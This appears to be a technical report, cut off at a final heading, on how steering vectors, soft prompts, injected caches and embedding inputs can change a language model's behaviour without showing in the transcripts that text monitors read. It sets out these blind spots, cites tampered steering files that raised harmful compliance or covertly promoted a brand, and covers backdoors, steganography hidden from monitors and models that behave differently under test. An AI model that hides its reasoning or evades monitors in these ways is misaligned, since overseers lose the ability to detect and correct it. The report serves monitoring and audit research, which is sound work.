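# Monitoring blind spots when model behaviour is induced through activations or soft prompts

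## How a language model turns text into vectors, and what a text monitor sees

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next, adding it, and repeating. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. Between input and output, the model works entirely on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, typically several thousand entries long. The companies that operate these models also run monitors, most of which read text, to catch dangerous requests, harmful answers and misbehaving agents.

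Monitoring the text is reasonable for an ordinary conversation, because the text determines the vectors. But a person who can give the model vectors directly can change its behaviour without changing the written prompt. Engineers developed most of these techniques to adapt a model to a new job with few resources, or to avoid processing the same long document twice. The blind spot in monitoring is a side effect, and where it occurs depends on how a model processes a prompt.

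### From a prompt to the next word

A program called the tokenizer first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. If each word in the prompt "The capital of France is" becomes one token, the result is six integers, five for the words and one for the special start symbol that commonly opens a sequence.

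The model looks up each integer in a large table and retrieves a vector, the token's embedding. All embeddings in a given model have the same length, called the model's width. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists widths from 768 for GPT-1 to 16,384 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and several models with seven or eight billion parameters share a width of 4,096. At that width, the six tokens become a grid of 6 × 4,096 numbers. The model does not use the words themselves after this lookup.

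A vector can enter at this point without passing through the tokenizer. The lookup returns only rows of the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, but the layers that follow accept any row of 4,096 numbers. Software that controls this step can therefore place extra rows in front of the six that need not match any token.

The rows next pass through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each block holds an attention layer and then a small feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path through these layers as a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its result. For one position, after k layers,

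x_k = e + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k

where e is the embedding and each f is what one layer contributed. Any vector that the model computes along the way is an activation.

Because the stream is a sum, a program that runs the model can add its own vector at any layer and position without otherwise changing the model. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively removes it, so the remaining layers compute with the added vector just as they do with the rest of the sum.

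So far every position has gone its own way, and the vector at "is" holds nothing about France. The attention layers carry information across. At each position the layer computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

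attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here K and V stack the keys and values, d is the vectors' dimension, and softmax turns scores into weights. If the query at "is" closely matches the key at "France", attention adds much of the value at "France" to the stream at "is".

Keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The dimensions that Xiao and Zhu give for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 imply 65,536 stored numbers per token across all layers. They divide running a model into two phases: prefilling, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache, and decoding, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. For decoding, they write the probability of an answer y as Pr(y | cache) instead of Pr(y | x), where x is the prompt, to emphasise that generation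 relies on the cache.

The cache is therefore another way to influence the model, because anyone who can write to it, or load one from elsewhere, can change what all later tokens attend to.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual vector at the last position by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. " Paris" presumably gets most of the probability. The program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and feeds it back in through the embedding table.

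For a normal prompt, the tokens and the weights determine every vector described here, apart from small rounding differences, so anyone who has the tokens and the model could recompute them all. Monitoring by transcript relies on this unstated assumption, which fails when someone inserts a vector directly at the embeddings, in the residual stream or through the cache.

### Soft prompts

Learning an input instead of writing one took its current form in 2021, when two groups froze a model's weights and trained only a few vectors. Fine-tuning, by contrast, retrains the full model and produces a complete modified copy for each task, which takes a lot of storage when there are many tasks. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the simpler of the two methods, which places a short block of learned vectors, the soft prompt, in front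 of the embedded input. With 20 such vectors, the six tokens above would become a grid of 26 rows, which the model then processes as usual.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the training objective compactly:

p* = argmin over p of E[ loss( M(p + x), y ) ]

M is the frozen model, whose weights do not change during training. x is an input from a set of examples, y is the output that the trainer wants for it, and E is the average over the examples. The plus sign means "placed in front of". The loss measures how far the model's prediction is from y. Training computes the loss, uses calculus to find which direction to move each number in p to reduce it, moves the numbers slightly, and repeats. Nothing in the formula requires a row of p to equal the embedding of a real token.

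A soft prompt's size is its number of vectors times the model's width. Twenty vectors of 4,096 entries contain 81,920 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes at two bytes each. Lester and colleagues give the example of a five-vector prompt, with 20,480 numbers, for an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model.

A few learned vectors can be enough to adapt a large model to a task. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning fell short of full fine-tuning in the smaller T5 models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single learned vector gave strong results, while most of the smaller models needed longer prompts to perform well. Lester and colleagues took this to suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to reach a target behaviour. Their tasks were benchmark questions with known answers, which are narrower than a chatbot's general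 behaviour.

Li and Liang (2021) had published a closely related method a few months earlier in *Prefix-Tuning*. They also prepend learned vectors, which they describe as "virtual tokens", but they supply them at every layer, as keys and values for later tokens to attend to. Their prefix therefore enters through the cache and not at the embeddings. They argue that a written prompt gives the trainer the least freedom because it must consist of the embeddings of real words, that free vectors at the input give more, and that free vectors at every layer give the most.

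Li and Liang trained a prefix 0.1% the size of GPT-2, measured in parameters, and the model turned data tables into sentences about as well as it did with full fine-tuning. The prefix method did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning when they used a different model to summarize news. Lester and colleagues describe their own method as a simplification of this one. It intervenes only at the input, which they see as an advantage because the model can then revise the prompt's intermediate representations based on the text that follows.

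### Steering vectors

A soft prompt adds positions to the sequence. Steering leaves the sequence alone and shifts the activations at positions that already exist:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation in the residual stream at some layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. With α at zero the model runs normally, and a negative α shifts the activation in the direction opposite to v.

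The usual recipe for v needs no training, only subtraction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, set it out for a common variant named contrastive activation addition. One collects two sets of prompts, one that exhibits a trait (sycophancy, say) and one that exhibits its opposite. One runs the model on all of them, records the activation at the same layer each time, averages within each set, and subtracts:

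v = mean(h, with the trait) − mean(h, without the trait)

In their version, each pair of prompts contains the same multiple-choice question but ends with different answer letters. The subtraction cancels what the two prompts share, and what remains should be the direction associated with the trait.

Suppose activations had only two entries. If the average activation is (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, then v = (2, 0). Steering with α = 1.5 turns an activation of (0.5, 4) into (3.5, 4), changing only the first entry. The arithmetic is the same in a real model, where the vectors have thousands of entries. Later layers compute their keys and values from the stream, so a shift applied while the model processes the prompt also ends up in the KV cache.

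### Compressed prompts and reusable caches

A compressed prompt is a few vectors that an encoder, often itself a language model, produces to replace a longer text. Training brings the model's next-token distribution given these vectors close to its distribution given the full text. Whether the model still refuses the same requests is a separate question. The purpose of compression is to reduce computation, since the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length, as Xiao and Zhu explain.

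A reusable cache is a KV cache that an operator keeps after one request and loads for another that begins with the same tokens, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. The server then computes keys and values only for the new part, which saves time and money. Some systems also prefill on one processor and decode on another, so they routinely copy caches between devices.

These vectors and caches are not suspicious in themselves. A cache that a server computed from logged tokens can be reproduced from the log. "Injected state" means any of these vectors or caches that comes from outside and does not appear in the transcript.

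### What the monitors receive

A text monitor is a person, a classifier or a model that judges a system from its written prompts, reasoning and outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have described the monitors they used in 2025 and 2026. These differ mainly in how much of that text they receive.

| Monitor | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Input classifier | The incoming prompt |
| Output classifier | The model's answer, without the prompt, while the model is still producing it |
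| Exchange classifier | The prompt alone at first, then each stretch of the answer together with the prompt |
| Reader of written reasoning | The reasoning text, and in some systems also the messages, tool calls and tool outputs |
| Human reviewer | Logs, often only those that an automatic monitor has flagged |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, paired an input classifier with an output classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier and paid testers to look for ways past each system. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. The comparison is uncertain because two is a small count and the systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that the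 difference in models mattered much. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run. In a later design, a cheaper classifier screened the traffic first and passed only about a tenth of it to the expensive one.

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through the problem, before they answer, and a monitor can read this text. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives user, developer and assistant messages, chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside its coverage. People see only the interactions that look problematic, partly for privacy and partly because OpenAI considers it impractical,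 if not impossible, for a person to review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer.

Monitors are being given more information, which seems to improve them, but the added information is all text. Even the fullest of these records, which contains every message and all the reasoning, has no field for a vector inserted ahead of the embeddings.

Placing it there requires white-box access, which means being able to read or change the model's weights and activations. A person with black-box access can only send text to the model and read text back, as a chatbot's customer does. A company that hosts a model on its own servers has white-box access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. But a company with white-box access may not use it for monitoring. Its text classifier may run on the same servers as the model and still read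 only a transcript, most of which a customer could have copied. Anthropic's newer system is a partial exception, because Cunningham and colleagues combine their text classifiers with activation monitors, small detectors that reuse the vectors the model computes anyway.

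## What a monitoring blind spot is, and what it is not

A text monitor works from the text that goes into a model, x, and the text that comes out, y. Here x includes every written message, among them the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the results of tool calls, and y includes everything the model writes, its reasoning as well as its answer. If someone also supplies an injected state, s, the output depends on both x and s:

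y ~ p(y | x, s)

The sign ~ means that y is a random draw from the distribution on the right. Without an injection, s is empty (∅), and the formula describes an ordinary conversation. The monitor's verdict, m(x, y), depends only on the record. The monitor has a blind spot wherever some state s that is absent from the record changes the distribution of answers, so that p(y | x, s) differs from p(y | x, ∅).

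A monitor that reads only the prompt and answer gives the same verdict on two runs where both match, even if someone steered the model in only one of them. A more capable monitor reading the same text has the same problem, because the two records are identical. A blind spot is specific to a particular monitor, since an activation monitor may detect a state that a text classifier cannot.

The answer can still carry some evidence about s. If the injector does not choose when to act by looking at the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

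odds of injection after reading y = odds before × p(y | x, s) / p(y | x, ∅)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more probable the answer is with the state than without it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of a practical monitor into two parts. The information gap is the mismatch between the behaviour the monitor expects from the model and the model's actual behaviour. Elicitation error is misjudgment of the output, which can happen even when the monitor has all the information it needs. An injected state s creates an information gap because the monitor expects p(y | x, ∅) while the model follows p(y | x, s). The paper shows that using the model as its own monitor removes the gap, but here the gap would remain if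 the monitoring copy ran without s.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a similar formula for AI agents, in which an action depends on the conversation and also on retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model. Much of that is text, so a fuller log would capture it, but it would not capture s.

### Hidden causes and hidden behaviour

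An injected state hides the cause of what a model does. Whether it also hides the behaviour depends on what the model writes.

In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) applied tampered steering vectors to two open-weight models and sent them harmful requests in plain wording. The attack success rate was between 20% and 55%, compared with less than 11% in seven of the eight set-ups when the vectors were untampered. Nothing in the prompts explains the difference, so the cause is hidden, but the behaviour was easy to recognise in the responses. Three language models judged the responses from their text and agreed closely on which were harmful (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

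An output classifier could therefore stop many such answers without knowing about the vector. The hidden cause matters more afterwards, when someone tries to fix the problem. A reviewer might blame the model's safety training and order more of it, when the fault is in a file that somebody loaded. Matsuoka similarly notes that compromises in different parts of an agent can leave the same trail of actions but need different evidence and remedies.

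Behaviour is hidden when no single transcript is enough to reveal it. If a steering vector makes a shopping assistant favour one brand slightly, each answer that names the brand is one the clean model might also have given. Cause and behaviour can be hidden separately:

| | Behaviour readable in one transcript | Behaviour visible only across many |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause in the text** | A written trick that gets a model to give harmful instructions | A written instruction to favour certain products discreetly |
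| **Cause in an injected state** | A steered model that gives harmful instructions | A steered model that mildly favours a brand |

People are poor at noticing discreet promotion. In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would have a 20% chance of being sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books and conceal that it was doing so, 40.7% of participants chose one, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. Participants' average accuracy in naming the promoted books was 9.5%, counting those who noticed nothing as zero.

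The participants were shoppers, each with one session, and nobody had asked them to look for manipulation. A trained reviewer might do better. The manipulation in this experiment also came from a written instruction, which anyone with access to the system prompt could have read. If a steering vector had the same effect, reading the system prompt would not reveal the cause.

### How many answers it takes to notice

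Suppose a model recommends a certain product in 20% of its answers when clean and in 40% when steered. A recommendation is twice as likely under steering, so seeing one doubles the odds that the model is steered. An answer without one multiplies those odds by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If a reviewer starts out believing that 1% of deployments are steered, a single recommendation raises the probability for this one to about 2%. Reading the answer more carefully doesn't make the presence or absence of a recommendation stronger evidence.

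Over several independent answers the ratios multiply, which means that their logarithms add. For a steered model, the average contribution of each answer is

0.4 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.75 = 0.2773 − 0.1726 ≈ 0.105 nats

A nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 takes ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, or about 66 answers. In 66 answers, the steered model would recommend the product about 26 times and the clean model about 13 times. The average evidence per answer is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Anwar and colleagues use it to measure the information gap.

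The figure of 66 is an average, so a monitor may need fewer or more answers. If it checks only once, after a preset number of answers, that number must be about 160 for a 95% chance of reaching 1,000 to 1. A monitor can instead keep a running total and raise an alarm when the total passes that level. A clean model then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm, however long the monitor runs.

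This method, called sequential testing, dates back to factory quality control in the 1940s. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of it to 23,020 admissions for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts, set to flag hospitals where the odds of dying were at least double those expected. The system flagged three hospitals, while the state's own reports flagged two. For language models, *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a sequential test that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate and, under its assumptions, eventually detects any shift of the kind it tests for.

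The number of answers depends heavily on the size of the shift. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a malicious steering file that raised the share of answers mentioning Tesla from 20.0% to 88.9% in one Llama model. The file also raised refusals of unsafe requests from 84% to 98%, so a buyer who tested its advertised purpose would have found that it worked. About six answers to shopping questions would have been enough to expose it. A smaller shift takes far longer:

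| Rate when steered (clean rate 20%) | Evidence per answer, in nats | Average number of answers for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.0012 | about 5,700 |
| 25% | 0.0074 | about 940 |
| 40% | 0.105 | 66 |
| 88.9% | 1.11 | about 6 |

The 25% row also applies when steering that produces a 40% rate affects only a quarter of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a comparable problem, in which a dishonest provider swaps in a different model for only some requests.

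The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If each conversation contains five answers and the model always repeats its first recommendation, the five provide no more evidence than one, so the monitor needs 66 conversations, or 330 answers.

It also assumes a known clean rate, which is harder to guarantee. Someone has to measure that rate on a model that is certainly clean, using similar questions, and it may change when a product's price falls or a competitor closes. In the example, if the true clean rate rises above about 29%, evidence of steering accumulates even when nobody has steered the model, and this eventually causes a false alarm. A real shift can also have causes other than a vector. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, a new system prompt and changes of hardware or software among the things that can alter a model's outputs.

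A monitor can still detect steering without being told which product to watch, but it needs more answers. Suppose it watches 1,000 products at once, each with a 20% clean rate and a possible 40% steered rate. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at one in 1,000, it can require odds of a million to one for each product. That takes 132 answers, twice as many as when the product is known.

Aggregate monitoring can therefore catch a lasting shift in something countable, which reviewing single transcripts cannot do in this example. Aggregate monitoring helps little against an injection that affects only one conversation.

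### Problems that resemble an injected state

Several other monitoring problems look similar. A useful test is whether an auditor with the complete text log and the exact weights that were running could reproduce the model's distribution of answers. With an injected state, the auditor could not, because s is missing. The auditor almost certainly couldn't write a prompt that substitutes exactly for s either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering.

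An adversarial string is text that an attacker adds to a prompt to get past a model's refusals. It often looks like gibberish, and it appears in the log, where any filter can examine it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) studies instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, which a web page or document can contain without displaying them. A human reviewer may miss these instructions, but a program that reads the stored characters can find them.

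Weight backdoors with written triggers come closer to being a blind spot. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) considers a supplier who ships altered weights that make a model silently ignore any content carrying a certain marker. The model otherwise behaves normally, and monitoring only its outputs does not reveal the attack. But the trigger is in the text, so an auditor with that text and the altered weights could reproduce the behaviour. An auditor can also test for suspected markers. A screening method ranked the true marker first among 192 candidates for every suspect model, although it could not find an unknown marker from scratch.

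A model may also hide a message inside ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define this by comparing two readers of similar ability, only one of whom can decode the message. They measure how much the text helps each reader with a task, and call the difference the steganographic gap. For example, if a passage of reasoning encodes hints for some programming tests, the reader who can decode them will pass more of the tests. A monitor in this situation has the message but can't decode it, whereas with an injected state the record need not contain any message.

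Some models do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calls this latent reasoning and leaves open whether the leading models will shift to it. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), such designs give up a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency. A text monitor then has much less to read. But the model computes these vectors from its prompt, and an auditor can recompute them, so they are not an injected state.

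The most ordinary of these problems is a system prompt that the operator withholds from the monitor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price. If the monitor cannot see the system prompt, the nudge resembles s in that it changes the answers but is missing from the record. The operator can easily fix this by adding the text to the record.

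That remedy would fail if the operator replaced the instruction with a steering vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering methods to imitate the change in activations that a written instruction causes. An operator who used such a method could disclose the full prompt without revealing the instruction.

### Hard cases

An adversarial image works much like a soft prompt. A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors and, as *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes, maps them into the language model's embedding space. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reviews earlier research in which small changes to an image's pixels controlled what such a model wrote.

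Whether the picture creates a blind spot depends on what the monitor's record includes. If the monitor receives the picture, the picture is part of x, and anyone with the model can recompute its vectors, even if the picture looks harmless to a person. If the monitor receives only the text of the conversation, the picture's vectors are an injected state. Some servers let a client supply such vectors directly, without a picture. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, lists image, audio and video embeddings among the inputs it accepts.

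An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an operator loads on top of a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without modifying the base weights. This report still counts adapters as part of the weights, because an auditor who has everything that was running has the adapter too.

However, a weight change and an injected state can have the same effect on a model. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* reproduced a backdoor with an adapter on a single layer, and then with only a steering vector. Adding a fixed vector at every position is mathematically the same as changing a constant in that layer. This is a change to the weights if the constant is saved in the model file, and an injected state if the software adds it while the model runs. A text monitor misses both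 equally, but an auditor has to look for the first in the model's files and the second in the program that runs the model.

**A private user with no monitor.** Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can steer it freely, often with nobody keeping a log. This activity is unmonitored, which is different from a blind spot, where a monitor exists but misses something. Recording activations may help a company whose text monitor misses an injected state, but it does nothing about a computer on which nobody records anything.

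### Who might inject a state

Users normally send only text, but some servers also accept vectors. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes a setting that lets clients send embeddings instead of written messages or alongside them. It warns operators to enable this only for "trusted users" because input of the wrong shape may crash the server. It does not warn about what the vectors might make the model do.

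One good reason to accept such input is privacy. NVIDIA's *prompt embeddings* recommends it because a client can convert sensitive data into embeddings before sending anything to the server. The server checks the format and size of the embeddings and skips the tokenizer. The host's text monitor has no prompt to read for that part of the input.

A third party can supply the steering vector, soft prompt or cache, as in the experiments with tampered steering files. Even the host that loads the file may then not know everything it does. Matsuoka lists more people who could plant hidden behaviour in an agent, including adapter authors, software package maintainers and anyone who breaks into a distribution service.

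The host has white-box access and can record s, but the customer sees only text, so the blind spot may be the customer's.

The developer is often also the host. In June 2026 Anthropic announced an injection of its own for its model Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company planned to modify queries and use steering in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours and began visibly sending requests that triggered the safeguard to another model, Opus 4.8. A changelog entry of June 11 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) refers to the earlier arrangement as the "initial version" of the safeguards. Users learned of the plan because Anthropic published it, and they probably could not have discovered it from one transcript.

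An evaluator may inject a state to make a test more realistic, since some models behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code more often in tests than in normal use. Steering then made it behave in tests as it would in normal use. The transcripts of such a test do not contain the steering vector, so others can interpret or repeat the results only if the evaluators report the steering and share the vector.

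## Whether a hidden state can be translated into text

A written equivalent of an injected state would largely close the blind spot, because an operator could add it to the log for any text monitor to read. A text could count as equivalent if it produced exactly the same activations as the state, if it produced only the same behaviour, or if it described the effect well enough to alert a reviewer. Text almost certainly cannot reproduce the exact activations caused by an ordinary steering vector, but it can often produce similar behaviour. Researchers can now get fairly good descriptions of soft prompts, at least of those not designed to mislead.

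### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

Mishra and colleagues start from the fact that there are more possible activations than possible prompts. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list them and the activations they produce. Activations are points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, and a list of points fills none of its volume, just as the whole numbers fill none of the length of a number line. A randomly chosen vector will therefore almost surely (with probability one, though exceptions exist) move an activation to a point that no prompt produces.

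The counting argument is conclusive only for random vectors at the first token. At later tokens, attention mixes in earlier activations that the vector has already shifted, so the result depends on the vector in a complicated way. People also compute steering vectors from the model's own activations instead of drawing them at random, and such a vector might happen to point from one prompt's activation to another's.

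To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues borrow a method from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations. Take two prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the activation at the last token of s in a model with weights θ. Define

h(θ) = ‖ r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ) ‖²

The two prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. If every part of the model is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, then h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For example, with a single weight, θ² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random θ almost surely misses both. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so h is not zero everywhere, and randomly chosen starting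 weights almost surely avoid a collision. Training preserves this because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set without volume.

The researchers also looked for collisions directly by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts, and found none in any of the models they tried. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

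The SipIt algorithm uses this property to recover a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. Some injected states therefore have an exact translation. If someone loads a cache that a model computed from unlogged text, an auditor with the model could in principle recover that text.

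Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to steering, using the distance between a steered activation and an unsteered one, and prove three theorems. The first two show that a steered activation almost surely differs from the activation that any given prompt produces at any position, whether the steering vector is random or computed as a difference of means, which is the usual method. The third shows that even if a vector is built to make a steered activation match another prompt's activation at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next. Each theorem concerns one pair of prompts at a time, but because the set of prompts is countable, the zero probabilities add up to zero and the results extend to all prompts.

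The theorem on difference-of-means vectors assumes that, within each of the two sets of prompts used to compute the vector, no position has the same token in every prompt. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical sets, but many models start every sequence with the same symbol, and chat models usually end every request with the same formatting tokens. The proof looks repairable, since it relies mainly on the last token, and in the simplest case a last token common to both sets cancels when the means are subtracted.

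The researchers then tested SipIt on three small chat models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B), using one vector that suppresses refusal and one that induces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, which the model then answered as it would without steering. A reviewer who saw only the recovered text would conclude that the model had not been steered. The evidence of steering is the remaining distance between the recorded activation and the nearest one that text can produce.

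Searches for other kinds of prompt also failed. Showing the Llama model 32 or 64 examples of answered harmful requests often overcame its refusals, but moved its activations further from the steered ones. Neither an automatic prompt optimiser nor a trained prefix of up to 15 vectors reproduced the steered answers, though the theorems do not cover trained prefixes. These searches used few test prompts and mostly very small models, so they illustrate the theorems but could not have established the result on their own.

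### What exact equality leaves open

Smoothness is the least troubling of the theorems' assumptions. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the functions that modern language models use and found that they are real-analytic, as the theorems require. A function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic because it has a corner at zero.

Finite precision is a bigger departure from the theory. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes almost 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations at one position. Some of those prompts must therefore share an activation, which means the theorem cannot be literally true of a model on a real computer. However, almost all of those prompts would be gibberish, and nobody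 has a practical way to find two that share an activation.

Rounding activations more coarsely makes collisions easier to find. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. Rounding the weights seems to matter less. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SipIt still recovered every prompt tested. Mishra and colleagues' theory does not cover rounding, though their tests gave similar results on a Llama model with 4-bit weights.

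For monitoring, the most important limitation of the theorems is that they are about exact equality. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Likewise, a steered activation can be very close to one that a prompt produces without matching any exactly. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations are to those that prompts produce.

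Nor do the theorems show that no prompt gives the same behaviour. One way to measure how well a text t replaces an injected state s is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers they produce:

D(s, t) = average over prompts x of KL( p(y | x, s) ‖ p(y | t + x) )

Here t + x means the text t followed by the prompt x. D is zero only if the two distributions of answers are identical for every prompt that counts in the average. A text for which D is 0.0001 nats per answer is not an exact replacement for s, but someone would need about 69,000 answers to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 on whether s or the text produced them.

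In some of Mishra and colleagues' experiments, text prompts came close to reproducing a steered model's behaviour but not its activations. When told to copy out a steered answer, the Llama model did so word for word, but its activations still differed from those under steering. They also tried a simple text attack on 572 harmful requests. In six models, between 77% and 99.7% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, compared with 98% to 100% under steering. In a seventh model, which had extra safety training against disturbed activations, the text attack never worked and steering worked 91% of the time, so resistance to one text attack is little evidence of resistance to steering. Similar rates do not imply similar answers, however, and a search for refusal phrases is a rough measure.

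Whether steering or prompting works better depends on the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits, and prompting Llama 3.1 8B averaged 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but struggles to supply knowledge that is not already active. If so, a written instruction could often produce the effects that steering produces best.

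### Prompting as a kind of steering

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte approach the relationship from the other side and treat prompting as a form of steering that the model carries out on itself. Give a model an instruction, record its activations as it writes an answer, then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. For each token of the answer,

h(with instruction) = h(without instruction) + Δ

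Every written instruction corresponds to a set of vectors Δ, one for each token and layer. Each Δ is the activation with the instruction minus the activation without it. For example, if an activation is (1, 2) without the instruction and (1.5, 2) with it, Δ is (0.5, 0).

A single steering vector could stand in for the instruction only if Δ had the same direction and the same size at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the size varied greatly. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and hardly any on others. They therefore trained a replacement that sets the strength from the activation itself:

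h′ = h + α λ(h) z

z is a fixed direction, α sets the overall strength, and λ(h) is a small learned function that can be near zero at one token and large at the next. They applied this at all layers and trained it to match the activations of the prompted model. At equal coherence, it expressed three personality traits slightly more strongly than prompting did in two Llama models, and clearly more strongly in Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 compared with 71.6). It was worse at following instructions about format, where it fell short of prompting in at least three of the four models tested.

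From the tenth layer of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the steered model's activations were closer to those of the prompted model it imitated than were the activations produced by a differently worded instruction for the same trait. For a steering vector of this kind, the instruction it imitates is therefore a good translation in practice.

The two views are compatible. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding one fixed vector at every token almost surely fails to match a prompt exactly. Adding Δ, which differs from token to token, does match the prompted activations exactly at that layer. Text can always be converted to vectors with one subtraction, but an auditor has to convert vectors to text, and a matching text may not exist and there are far too many prompts to search through.

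### Reading a soft prompt through its nearest tokens

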